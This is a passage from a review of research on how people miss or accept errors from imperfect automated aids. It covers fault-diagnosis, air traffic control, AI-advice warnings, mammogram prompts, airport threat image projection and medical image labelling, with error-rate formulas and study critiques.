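In most studies that compare aids that give no advice with aids that give wrong advice, participants expect one kind of failure more than the other. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, avoided this by testing only the first failure each participant encountered. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process control task, either with an aid or, in a control group, without one. The aid gave correct advice for several trials. Then, without warning, it gave one group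 no advice and another group wrong advice.

Correct advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong or missing advice reversed these gains. When the advice disappeared, participants took longer to diagnose and were somewhat less accurate. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues interpret the smaller loss of accuracy as complacency and the larger one as automation bias.

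This result seems to conflict with the monitoring experiments, where people overlooked an aid's misses about twice as often as its false alarms. The results may differ because an operator who expects a diagnosis and gets none knows the aid has not helped and can start working on the problem. When an alarm fails to go off, everything looks normal and nothing prompts the operator to act. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, the 80% of participants who missed the first unreported fault had no such prompt. A risk analyst should therefore use separate error rates for missing diagnoses and missing alarms.

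*Research*, Clegg's overview of his projects, lists the 2015 experiment as part of NASA-funded work on sudden automation failures, which aimed to predict how astronauts would perform on long missions. The participants had only several trials with their aid, so error rates for both kinds of failure could be higher after months of reliable advice on such a mission.

Wickens and colleagues recommend that a decision aid show when it has low confidence in its advice. This would make some wrong answers more like missing advice, which people handled better. It would not help when the aid gives wrong advice with high confidence. Operators who have learned that doubtful advice carries a warning may also check advice without a warning even less.

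## Stated failure rates in simulated air traffic control

When an aid fails often, people experience more failures and also come to expect them. Most of the experiments described so far changed both together, so they cannot show whether expectation alone makes people more likely to catch a failure. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) separated the two in an air traffic control simulation. Every participant with an aid experienced exactly one failure, and only the instructions about the aid's reliability differed.

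### One missed conflict under different instructions

In air traffic control, a conflict is a pair of aircraft that will pass too close to each other unless someone intervenes. Some participants had to find every conflict themselves, while others had an aid that detected and resolved conflicts. The instructions described the aid's reliability as either constant or variable. The aid missed one conflict, at a time when participants expected its reliability to be either high or low.

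Participants were better at detecting the conflict that the aid missed when they expected low reliability. Until then they had only seen the aid succeed, so they could not have learned from its performance that it was unreliable. Beliefs about an aid can therefore change the conditional error rate even if the aid behaves the same way.

Participants trusted the aid more if they expected high reliability, and their trust also grew the longer the aid worked without failing. The aid reduced their workload and made them feel less engaged in the task. They did no better on the tasks that the aid left to them, so they do not seem to have used the spare capacity well.

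Given this result, applying the ideal-criterion formula from the mammogram section to aid failures requires p to be the failure rate the operator believes, because operators cannot adjust to a rate they do not know. Whatever the true rate, an operator with d′ = 2 who regards misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss 38% of failures if they believed the aid failed in 20% of cases, and 83% if they believed it failed in 2%.

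The instructions may have had a stronger effect than similar information would have at work. A participant who hears that the aid is now less reliable may guess that the experimenter has planned a failure for this part of the session. Bowden and colleagues argue that operators in the field also form expectations that depend on the situation. But a controller who expects an aid to do worse in a storm will see it work perfectly in many storms, and may stop taking extra care.

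*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which participants accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off when they leave, and watch for conflicts. The more advanced of two aids orders one aircraft in a conflicting pair to climb 1,000 feet as soon as the participant has accepted the second aircraft. When this aid fails, both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and the display still lists the aid as active. If the participant does not intervene in time, an alert sounds and the aircraft turn yellow.

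In that experiment, the aid failed on 6 of 30 conflicts (20%) over three half-hour scenarios. Participants who overlooked the first failure would have heard the alert and known that the aid could fail before the other five. In an experiment with only one failure per participant, the alert comes too late to affect the result.

### A simpler aid alongside an advanced one

The same research group later tested whether the reliability of a simple aid affects how well people catch the failure of an advanced one. The simple aid highlighted conflicts and near misses but left the participant to resolve the conflicts. The advanced aid resolved conflicts by itself. Each of the 192 participants had one or both aids, and the automation failed once.

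| Aids | What failed | Miss rate compared with the advanced aid alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Advanced aid only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Simple aid only | Simple aid | 42 points higher |

Participants whose simple aid kept working also detected the failure 23.6 seconds faster than those who had only the advanced aid. The highlighting showed them where to look. When it failed too, participants probably took the lack of a highlight to mean that there was nothing to find.

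If the four groups were equal in size, each had 48 people, so the 8-point reduction represents about four people and the 42-point increase about 20, which makes the smaller difference much less certain. Although every participant encountered one failure, the miss rate varied by 50 points between the best and worst groups. Knowing how often an aid fails is therefore not enough to predict how many failures people will catch, because this also depends on which other signals they have learned to rely on.

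### Estimating a failure rate from experience

A short session tells people very little about rare failures. If an aid has been right n times in a row, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, is

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an aid has made no errors so far, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 26% after 10 cases, 10% after 30, and 0.3% after 1,000. A participant who has watched an aid correctly resolve 30 conflicts therefore has no good reason to reject a statement that it fails in 5% of cases, but an operator who has watched it resolve thousands without error does.

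A simple model describes how a stated rate loses its influence. Suppose a person gives a stated failure rate s as much weight as N cases of their own experience. After n correct cases without a failure, their estimate is

estimated failure rate = s × N/(N + n)

With s = 20% and N = 50, the estimate falls to 13% after 25 correct cases and to 1% after 1,000. Instructions can therefore have a large effect in a half-hour experiment and almost none on someone who has used the aid for a year. Bowden and colleagues did not test this model, but it fits the growth in trust they observed before the failure.

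*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* describes experiments lasting two and four days in which the introduction to an aid understated or overstated its reliability. Participants at first believed what they had heard. Those who had heard too high a figure held accurate views after the first day, while those who had heard too low a figure underestimated the aid throughout. This may be because a failure contradicts a claim of high reliability, whereas a correct case is compatible with almost any claim.

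The false statements made little difference to how much participants used the aid, which seems to conflict with the air traffic control result. However, participants in the longer experiments could also judge the aid from days of experience, and using an aid's advice differs from noticing that it has missed something. In these experiments, the statements changed what participants believed about the aid, but only the air traffic control experiment tested whether they affect the detection of a single failure.

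*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how closely users' estimates follow an aid's true reliability when the experimenters vary exposure to the aid and how noticeable its errors are. Noticeability matters because operators can count only the failures they see. If they simply counted these, their estimate would be

perceived failure rate = aid-failure prevalence × (1 − conditional error rate)

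In the Berlin alarm experiment, the group with the rarest failures guessed 13%, although counting the failures would have given them about 3%. The warning they had read beforehand may have influenced their guess more than the few failures they saw.

Gradual changes in reliability are even harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people could report that an aid had become less reliable. The aid's reliability started at 75% or 90% and then stayed the same or fell by 5% or 10%, and the analysis covers up to 100 trials. An aid that drops from 90% to 85% correct will make 15 errors in 100 trials on average instead of 10, but an unchanged aid would make 15 or more about 7% of the time by chance. Even someone who noticed every error could not be sure that the aid had changed. Operators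 at work may therefore keep relying on an outdated estimate of an aid's reliability.

Other experiments vary the aid's actual reliability. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people a program that recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send on each of 120 missions. The program was 65% reliable for some participants and 90% for others, and they could learn how often it was wrong from feedback after every mission. Participants with the more reliable program were more likely to accept wrong advice, even when the program showed more of its calculations. Because the program's actual reliability differed between the groups, this result cannot isolate the effect of a stated failure rate.

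Gegoff and colleagues also counted the program as unreliable on a mission if it gave inaccurate information but still recommended the right vehicle. The less reliable program gave inaccurate information on 42 of the 120 missions, but its recommendation was wrong on only some of these. Treating "65% reliable" as an aid-failure prevalence of 35% would therefore overstate how often the advice was wrong.

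### Warnings about AI errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether messages about AI errors reduce commission errors. Participants in three online experiments classified images of fictitious tissue samples as diseased or healthy, depending on which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on 10 (16.7%), but never within the first ten. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

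In the first experiment (175 students), one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second experiment (198 participants) used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The third experiment (243 participants) repeated this and added a group without AI.

| Experiment | Message | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors on such samples after the AI was off |
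|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

Within each experiment, the AI made the same errors for every group that used it, so differences between these groups must come from the message or from chance. In the first experiment, participants who were given no figure followed wrong suggestions more often as the session went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" remained cautious. The difference between these two groups was significant in the second half of the assisted phase, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not. The experiment therefore offers only weak support for stressing errors instead of accuracy.

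The same general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment, by about 12 percentage points, but not in the third, where the reduction was about 3 points. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The average reduction, weighted by each experiment's precision, was about 9 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). A warning of this kind probably helps, but people with the AI still make far more errors on these samples than people without it.

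Vicente and Matute also point out that earlier studies did not consistently find that information about errors makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. One of these studies, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, deals with AI advice in personnel selection.

People's estimates of the failure rate do not explain the effect of the messages. Students who received no figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time. This was the most accurate estimate of any group, yet these students followed the AI's wrong suggestions most often. Students who read "80% correct" estimated a higher failure rate on average than those who read "20% wrong" (35% versus 27%), but made more errors. A message may work by prompting people to compare each suggestion with the sample, whatever failure rate they estimate.

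The design also makes the error rates harder to interpret. The AI was wrong on every sample with one particular mix of colours and right on all the others, so a participant who noticed the pattern could reject all the later errors. The spread of scores suggests that many participants either did this or kept accepting the errors. Among students given no figure in the first experiment, individual error rates had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two answers from the same person. Their 590 answers to wrong suggestions therefore contain about as much information as 90 independent ones.

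After working with the AI, unwarned participants in the third experiment made errors on 24% of the samples in the last column of the table, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. An experimenter who tests people without the aid only after they have used it may therefore get a baseline that is too high, and would then underestimate how many errors the aid causes.

### What participants learn before the first case

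Experimenters can lead participants to expect failures without intending to. They may describe the study on the consent form as one about errors in automated systems, or mention in the instructions that the aid is imperfect. Many participants will also guess that an experiment about an aid would have little point if the aid never failed.

Practice has a similar effect. *Check the box!* cites research in which people who had experienced an aid's errors in training later checked its advice more carefully, as Bahner and colleagues found for missed faults. Practice without the aid can also draw attention to the kind of problem the aid will miss, as the single malfunction in Molloy and Parasuraman's practice block may have done. Participants in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment judged 560 pairs of aircraft and controlled traffic manually for half an hour before they used the aid, so they were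 well prepared to find conflicts themselves.

Participants can therefore be alert to failures even in a study that includes only one. If the aid fails on one of 30 conflicts, the aid-failure prevalence is 3%. But if the instructions and practice have led participants to expect failures in 20% of cases, their conditional error rate may be closer to that of operators whose aid does fail that often.

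For someone else to reuse a conditional error rate, a report needs to state:

- the exact wording of everything participants read or heard about the aid's reliability, including the consent form
- how many practice cases they had with and without the aid, and how many failures these contained
- the number of cases and aid failures in the main session, and the position of each failure
- what counted as an aid failure, what evidence could reveal it, and how long participants had to respond
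- whether an alarm or other feedback told participants about their errors
- the number of people who missed the first failure, reported separately from later ones
- the error rate of people who did the same task without the aid for the same length of time

Knowing what failure rate participants expected just before the first failure would also help. Asking them during the session could make them more alert, and asking them afterwards would give an answer influenced by the failure. An experimenter could instead stop the session for a separate group just before the first failure and ask that group. Trust ratings would be a poor substitute, since participants in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues who reported more trust than their own average then resolved more of the conflicts that the aid had missed.

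## Incorrect computer prompts in mammogram search

Some breast screening software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram to prompt the radiologist to look there. The number of cancers it leaves unmarked depends on how good the software is and how many women have cancer. If 2% of 1,000 images show a cancer and the software fails to mark 20% of the cancers, it marks 16 of the 20 cancers and misses 4. A missing prompt can therefore lead to an omission error on only 4 of the 1,000 images.

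### The value of a prompt when cancers are rare

The software also marks healthy tissue. If it puts a prompt on 24% of the 980 healthy images, the reader sees about 235 false prompts alongside the 16 true ones. The share of prompted images that really show a cancer is the positive predictive value of the prompt:

predictive value = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of images with a cancer, h is the share of cancers that the software marks, and f is the share of healthy images that it marks. With h at 80% and f at 24%, the formula gives:

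| Images with a cancer | Prompted images that show a cancer | Unprompted images that show a cancer | Unprompted cancers per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 21% | 100 |
| 10% | 27% | 2.8% | 20 |
| 2% | 6.4% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 0.86% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 1.7 |

The last row uses an estimate for UK screening from *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (2017), by Kunar, Watson and colleagues.

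When half of the images show a cancer, readers have good reason to believe a prompt and to keep looking when there is none. When only 2% show a cancer, about 15 of every 16 prompted images are healthy, and only about 1 in 190 unprompted images shows a cancer. Readers can learn to ignore prompts while still trusting that unprompted images are healthy. Ignoring prompts reduces commission errors but also leads readers to dismiss cancers that the software found.

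The ideal-criterion formula gives the size of the combined effect. For a reader with d′ = 2 who has independent evidence from the image, a drop from 50% to 2% raises the ideal criterion by 1.9. The lack of a prompt multiplies the odds against a cancer by 3.8, which raises the criterion by a further 0.7. If the reader regards misses and false alarms as equally bad, the shares of cancers missed are:

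| Images with a cancer | Missed with a prompt | Missed without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 37% |
| 2% | 63% | 95% |

Real readers give misses more weight and should miss far fewer cancers. But the calculation shows that an experiment can match the software's accuracy exactly and still greatly underestimate omission errors if it includes too many cancers.

### Prompts in a search for one cancer

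Kunar and colleagues studied incorrect computer prompts in five experiments at the University of Warwick, each with 24 people who had no medical training. The researchers pasted images of masses into real mammograms of healthy breasts. Participants pressed one key if they saw a mass and another if they did not. They could correct a mistaken keypress while the next image was on screen, and they received no feedback.

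The first experiment had no prompts, and the target was always the same cancer. Participants missed 0.7% of the cancers when half of the images contained one, and 10.2% when 2% of the images did. They reported a cancer in fewer than 1% of healthy images in both conditions.

In the second experiment, the prompt was a red box. Each participant searched a set of 200 images, half of which showed a cancer, and a set of 5,000 images, 2% of which did, spread over five sessions. Each set therefore contained 100 cancers. In each set, the box surrounded 60 of the cancers, appeared elsewhere in the breast for 20, and was absent for 20. It also appeared on 24% of healthy images. Participants knew that the box would usually mark the cancer but could be missing or in the wrong place.

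| | 50% cancers | 2% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, box in the right place | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Cancers missed, box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Cancers missed, no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Cancers missed in the first experiment, without any aid | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Healthy images reported as cancer, box | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Healthy images reported as cancer, no box | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The conditional error rate for unmarked cancers was 15 times as high when cancers were rare. An experimenter who tested only the condition with common cancers would conclude that a missing box raises the miss rate about 1 percentage point above that of people without an aid. When cancers were rare, the increase was about 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 27. The comparison is between two groups of people, and the group with boxes searched five times as many images at the low prevalence,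 so boredom may explain part of the difference.

Correct boxes did not make up for the incorrect ones. At low prevalence, the average of the three miss rates, weighted by the number of cancers in each category, is 11.5%, slightly higher than the 10.2% miss rate without the aid.

Participants missed more cancers when the image had no box than when it had a box in the wrong place. They had a reason to search images with a box more carefully, because 6.4% of those images contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of images without a box. When cancers were rare, participants also missed 5.6% of the cancers that were inside a box. Only 4.8% of boxes surrounded a cancer at that prevalence, compared with 58% at the high prevalence, so participants may have started to dismiss the boxes.

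These results support the idea that people with an aid cut their own search short, which reduces sensitivity. A stricter criterion alone cannot explain them, because it would have reduced false alarms, and false alarms on images without a box were at least as common when cancers were rare. Calculated from the average error rates, d′ on these images falls from about 4.5 at high prevalence to 2.7 at low prevalence. In the experiment without an aid, it falls less, from about 5.0 to 4.1. These estimates are rough because many error rates are close to zero, but the response times also support this explanation. Participants spent 0.87 seconds on a healthy image without a box when cancers were common and 0.67 seconds when they were rare.

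### Several kinds of mass

Looking for one familiar cancer is much easier than reading real mammograms, so the other three experiments used four cancers and four harmless masses. Participants had to find a mass and then decide whether it was cancerous. Without boxes, they missed 8.5% of cancers when half of the images contained a mass, and 20.0% when 4% did.

The fourth experiment added boxes to this task, and its participants searched at both low and high prevalence. A separate group in the fifth experiment searched only at high prevalence.

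| | Fourth experiment, 50% masses | Fourth experiment, 4% masses | Fifth experiment, 50% masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, box in the right place | 2.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Cancers missed, box in the wrong place | 24.8% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
| Cancers missed, no box | 13.5% | 16.3% | 14.6% |
| Healthy images reported as a mass, box | 45.6% | 47.0% | 11.3% |
| Healthy images reported as a mass, no box | 27.4% | 32.2% | 6.9% |

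The rarity of masses had no significant effect on misses this time. Kunar and colleagues suggest that searching for many kinds of mass was so demanding that participants relied on the boxes at either prevalence. They ran the fifth experiment to check whether habits from the long session with rare masses had carried over to the short one. Misses remained high in the new group, so they rejected carryover as the explanation.

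The false alarms weaken the paper's conclusion. Participants in the fourth experiment reported masses in healthy images about four times as often as those in the fifth, even at the same prevalence. People who report masses so readily will also miss fewer of them. Estimated sensitivity (d′) for cancers without a box was about 2.5 in the fifth experiment and 1.4 at the low prevalence in the fourth, even though the miss rates were similar. The difference could come from carry-over or from who took part. False-alarm rates in the fourth experiment had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, so some participants must have reported a mass in most healthy images with a box, and others in very few.

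So many false alarms also make the miss rates too low. Participants did not have to point to the mass, so someone who overlooked a cancer but mistook the tissue inside a misplaced box for a mass still scored a hit. If people who overlook a cancer report a mass as often as they do in healthy images, the true miss rate is

true miss rate = measured miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

At the low prevalence in the fourth experiment, the correction raises the miss rate from 24% to 46% for cancers with a misplaced box, and from 16% to 24% for those without a box. It makes almost no difference in the second experiment, where false alarms were rare.

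Participants also had to judge whether each mass they found was cancerous. In the fourth experiment, they correctly classified 60% of the cancers they had found outside a misplaced box, compared with 74% when there was no box. They may have assumed that the software would have marked a dangerous mass. The conditional error rate with a misplaced box is therefore 25% if only overlooked cancers count as errors, but roughly 55% if cancers that participants found and called harmless are also included.

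### Optional prompts, later prompts and text

US rules require radiologists to read a mammogram alone before they see the software's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested whether this order reduces errors. In each of two experiments, 20 people without medical training searched 1,000 images under each of two conditions, and 10% of the images contained cancer. The boxes for cancers were correct, misplaced or missing in the same proportions as before.

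In the first experiment, participants either saw the boxes immediately or could ask for them after giving an initial answer. When they could ask, they did so on only 34% of images, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed more cancers with optional boxes than with immediate ones (32% versus 26%), but reported a cancer in fewer healthy images (17% versus 30%). Some participants did not take the task very seriously, and Kunar had to discard about 14% of the responses because they came within a fifth of a second, too soon to have searched the image.

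Optional prompts complicate the measurement of automation bias because an incorrect prompt cannot mislead a reader who never looks at it. A conditional error rate for all images therefore mixes aided and unaided decisions. When participants asked for the prompt boxes, they made more false alarms with incorrect boxes than when the boxes appeared immediately. Experimenters should report how often participants consulted the aid and give a separate error rate for those cases.

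In the second experiment, participants always saw the boxes after their initial answer. They missed 21% of cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared immediately, with no significant change in false alarms. The improvement came from images with a misplaced box. For cancers without a box, neither optional nor later prompts made a significant difference. People have little reason to search the same image again when no box appears, and the second answer took 0.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds for the first.

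Some of the improvement with misplaced boxes may not be real because here, too, participants did not have to show where the cancer was. Someone who had found nothing could see a box in the wrong place, change the answer to "present" and score a hit.

People may also search less thoroughly if they know that prompts will come later. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people looked at less of the image before the prompts appeared than when they expected no prompts. So even a first reading, done before the prompts appear, may be a poor measure of how well someone would read without the software.

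The Warwick researchers later replaced the boxes with text messages. They ran four experiments with 152 people in total. In these experiments, 10% of the images contained a cancer, and the message was wrong for a third of the cancers and a third of the healthy images. Participants missed more cancers when the message did not indicate one. They also missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message, including statements that a cancer was absent or unlikely, than when messages appeared only for suspected cancers. An explicit all-clear may therefore discourage searching more than the lack of a warning does, although different people took part in each experiment.

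Another three experiments tested statements about the prompts' fallibility, similar to the warnings about AI errors in the previous section. A mild statement had no significant effect. A stronger one told participants that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. When half of the images contained a cancer, people who read the stronger statement missed fewer cancers outside misplaced boxes than people who read that the boxes were helpful. When 10% of the images contained a cancer, the stronger statement reduced false alarms but did not significantly reduce misses. A warning that seems effective in a test with many cancers may fail to prevent omission errors in screening, where cancers are even rarer than 10%.

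### Professional readers and real software errors

There is some evidence that prompts can also mislead trained radiologists, although they may be better at ignoring a misplaced box and take much longer over an image than the second or so that most of these participants spent. Kunar and colleagues cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which radiologists were more likely to miss masses in areas without a prompt. The Zheng study used 45 images with a mass and 65 without, a far higher share with masses than in screening.

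An early experiment by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) also used a set of cases in which the software often failed. Twenty professional readers examined 60 cases with the software's prompts, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Thirty cases had cancer, and the software's output was wrong for half of these 30. The readers with prompts found fewer of the cancers, and the difference was largest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

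Cancers with incorrect prompts made up 25% of all cases in this set, while unmarked cancers made up 0.4% in the example at the start of this section. If the frequent failures made the readers more careful, the experiment understates how often readers miss an unmarked cancer at work. However, it probably overstates the overall loss of accuracy, because software that correctly marks most cancers would help readers more often and mislead them less often.

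The cancers that real software misses also differ from those left unmarked in the Warwick experiments. Kunar and colleagues placed the cancers and boxes at random, so the cancers without a box should have been no harder to see than the others. Real software detects between 57% and 85% of cancers, depending partly on how suspicious they look, so the ones it misses are likely to be subtle and difficult for radiologists too. Their difficulty raises the conditional error rate even if the software doesn't change how people search, so a baseline from unaided readers, as in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, is especially important.

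### Changing prompt accuracy separately

None of the Warwick experiments varied the accuracy of the prompts separately from the prevalence of cancer. In the box experiments, 60% of targets had a correct box, 20% had a misplaced one and 20% had none at every prevalence tested (2%, 4%, 10% and 50% of images). The results show the effect of using the same software on populations with different rates of cancer, but they do not show the effect of improving the software.

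The overall aid-failure prevalence is also misleading here because it combines failures that changed in opposite directions. In the second 2017 experiment, the box was wrong or missing in 32% of all images at high cancer prevalence and 24% at low cancer prevalence. Between those conditions, cancers without any box fell from 10% of images to 0.4%, while misleading boxes on healthy images rose from 12% to 23%. For software like this, an analyst needs a separate prevalence for each kind of failure.

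Kunar describes a similar pair of 2020 experiments by Drew, Guthrie and Reback, in which people searched for a letter T among letter Ls. Incorrect prompts did more harm when the T was rare, and letting people request prompts reduced the harm. These results support the Warwick finding in a task without medical images, but they also concern target prevalence.

Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett noted in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs* that there was little to no research on how prevalence affects people working with an automated aid. In their experiment, people made quick judgments with and without an aid, at equal and low target prevalences. The aid improved sensitivity, but people worked less efficiently with it. Their performance with each display depended strongly on when they used it. Testing the same people under several conditions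 can therefore make the conditions harder to compare, which may also have happened in the fourth Warwick experiment.

The ideal-criterion formula predicts that if the software marked more of the cancers, readers would miss a larger share of the unmarked ones. If it left 5% of cancers unmarked instead of 20%, and still marked 24% of healthy images, the lack of a prompt would multiply the odds against a cancer by 15 instead of 3.8. With cancers in half of the images and d′ = 2, the predicted miss rate for unmarked cancers would rise from 37% to 64%. Total omission errors would still fall from about 37 to 16 per 1,000 images, because there would be only a quarter as many unmarked cancers.

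Testing this prediction would require at least four conditions, with cancers in 2% or 50% of images and prompts missing for 5% or 20% of the cancers. The condition with rare cancers and accurate prompts would need by far the most images, since it has only one unmarked cancer per 1,000 images. In the second Warwick experiment, 24 people gave 480 responses to unmarked cancers at the low prevalence. To collect as many with the more accurate prompts, researchers would need 96 people to search 5,000 images each.

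## Test items seeded into live work

Studying rare events in a laboratory requires long sessions. An organisation whose staff already handle hundreds of thousands of real cases can avoid these sessions by adding test items with known answers to their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports have long done this in baggage screening, and a 2026 field experiment did it on a platform where people label medical images.

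### Threat image projection at airports

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds pictures of weapons and other prohibited items to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. A screener logs in at the X-ray machine with a personal ID and inspects bags for about 20 minutes before moving to another position.
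2. In 2.9% of the images, the software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item at a random place in the bag.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and a message immediately states whether the software had added one.
4. If it had, the screener inspects the same bag again without the added item. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.

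Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a screener who does not respond in time sees a message that they missed a projected item. Airports typically project items onto 1% to 4% of bags. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues each saw an average of 345 projected items in half a year, which implies that each inspected about 12,000 bags.

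Airports, security companies and governments use the hit rate, the share of projected items that a screener finds, for quality control. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate is below a set threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their results. TIP is also meant to improve detection by making threats less rare and giving screeners regular feedback.

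A single screener's hit rate depends heavily on chance unless it covers many items. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected items shown to 728 screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves and correlated the halves to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. In the first half-year, 93 items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for rough comparisons. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score affects someone's job, required 357. By the last half-year, screeners found so many of the items that their scores differed little, and the numbers of items required had risen to 189 and 728. No screener had seen 728 items.

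The hit rate also does not measure false alarms. The airport's system recorded only how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so an analyst cannot separate a screener's sensitivity from their criterion. Systems for checked baggage can avoid this problem by showing stored images of whole bags, some of them harmless.

### Projected items compared with real ones

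The hit rate for projected items predicts the hit rate for real ones well only if the two look alike. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta et al., 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. They judged that 24% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as an item that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and 26% showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The problems were far more common when the software had placed the item among loose objects in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

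Unrealistic items are probably easier to find. Screeners at that airport found 88% of all projected items, a miss rate of 12%. If they found every unrealistic item, their miss rate for realistic ones would be about 18%. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start searching for the flaws instead of weapons.

Covert tests provide a better comparison, because someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues found 79% of the items in 1,184 such tests, a lower rate than for projected items. Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the covert item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and none in another.

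TIP therefore seems better at ranking screeners than at estimating how many real threats they miss. An analyst who took a human error probability from a 90% TIP hit rate would use 10%, about half the 21% that screeners missed in the covert tests. Some of that gap may be because the covert items were harder to see. The airport's average TIP hit rate also rose over the four years, either because screeners became more skilled or because they learned to recognise the stored pictures. The airport replaced at least 10% of the pictures each year, so many of them stayed in use for a long time.

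The feedback can itself cause errors. A screener who presses the button and learns that the software had not projected anything may conclude that the bag is safe, although any suspicious object in it might then be a real threat. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly because such tests remind screeners that a threat can be real.

### Rare items in a baggage-search game

TIP makes threats more common overall, but a particular threat can still be extremely rare. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, psychologists at Duke University, studied the effect of this rarity using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-ray images for prohibited items. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that they analysed about 20 million searches for 78 kinds of item, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare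 Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* gives the number of searches as about 200 million.

In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, 30 of the 78 items each appeared in less than 0.15% of searches, and players found these only 27% of the time. They found items that appeared in more than 1% of searches 92% of the time. Detection rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of an item's frequency, which explained 92% of the variation between items. Chance has almost no effect on these figures, since even an item with a frequency of 0.1% would appear about 20,000 times in 20 million searches.

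Half of the bags in the game contained a prohibited item, so players had no reason to expect an empty bag or give up early, but they still missed nearly three quarters of the rarest items. If professional screeners behave the same way, projecting many images of guns and knives will do little to help them find a type of bomb that is not in the picture library. However, Mitroff and Biggs used the game's existing item frequencies rather than assigning them at random. Some rare items may also have been harder to see, and players had less practice at recognising them.

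*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) combined a search of this kind with an automated aid. Participants judged whether X-ray images of bags contained a knife, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied several features of the task, including the timing of the advice and the prevalence of knives, and performance was similar in all of them. It came closest to a model in which people simply accept the aid's answer half of the time. If a person follows that model and makes errors in a share e of cases when working alone, their conditional error rate is

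conditional error rate = 0.5 + 0.5e

With an e of 20%, this gives 60%. The similar results might suggest that prevalence matters little when people have an aid but, as in the Warwick experiments, the aid's accuracy did not vary.

### Feedback items in medical image labelling

Test items are also used in producing training data for AI systems, where many people label the same images. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether each white blood cell they saw was a blast (a cancerous cell).

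Two thirds of the images were the ones to be labelled, and participants received no feedback on them. Blasts always made up 20% of these. The other third were test images with known answers, mixed in at random, and participants learned after each one whether they were right. Blasts made up 20% of the test images for some participants and 50% for others. Epping and colleagues knew the correct answers to all the images, so they could score both kinds.

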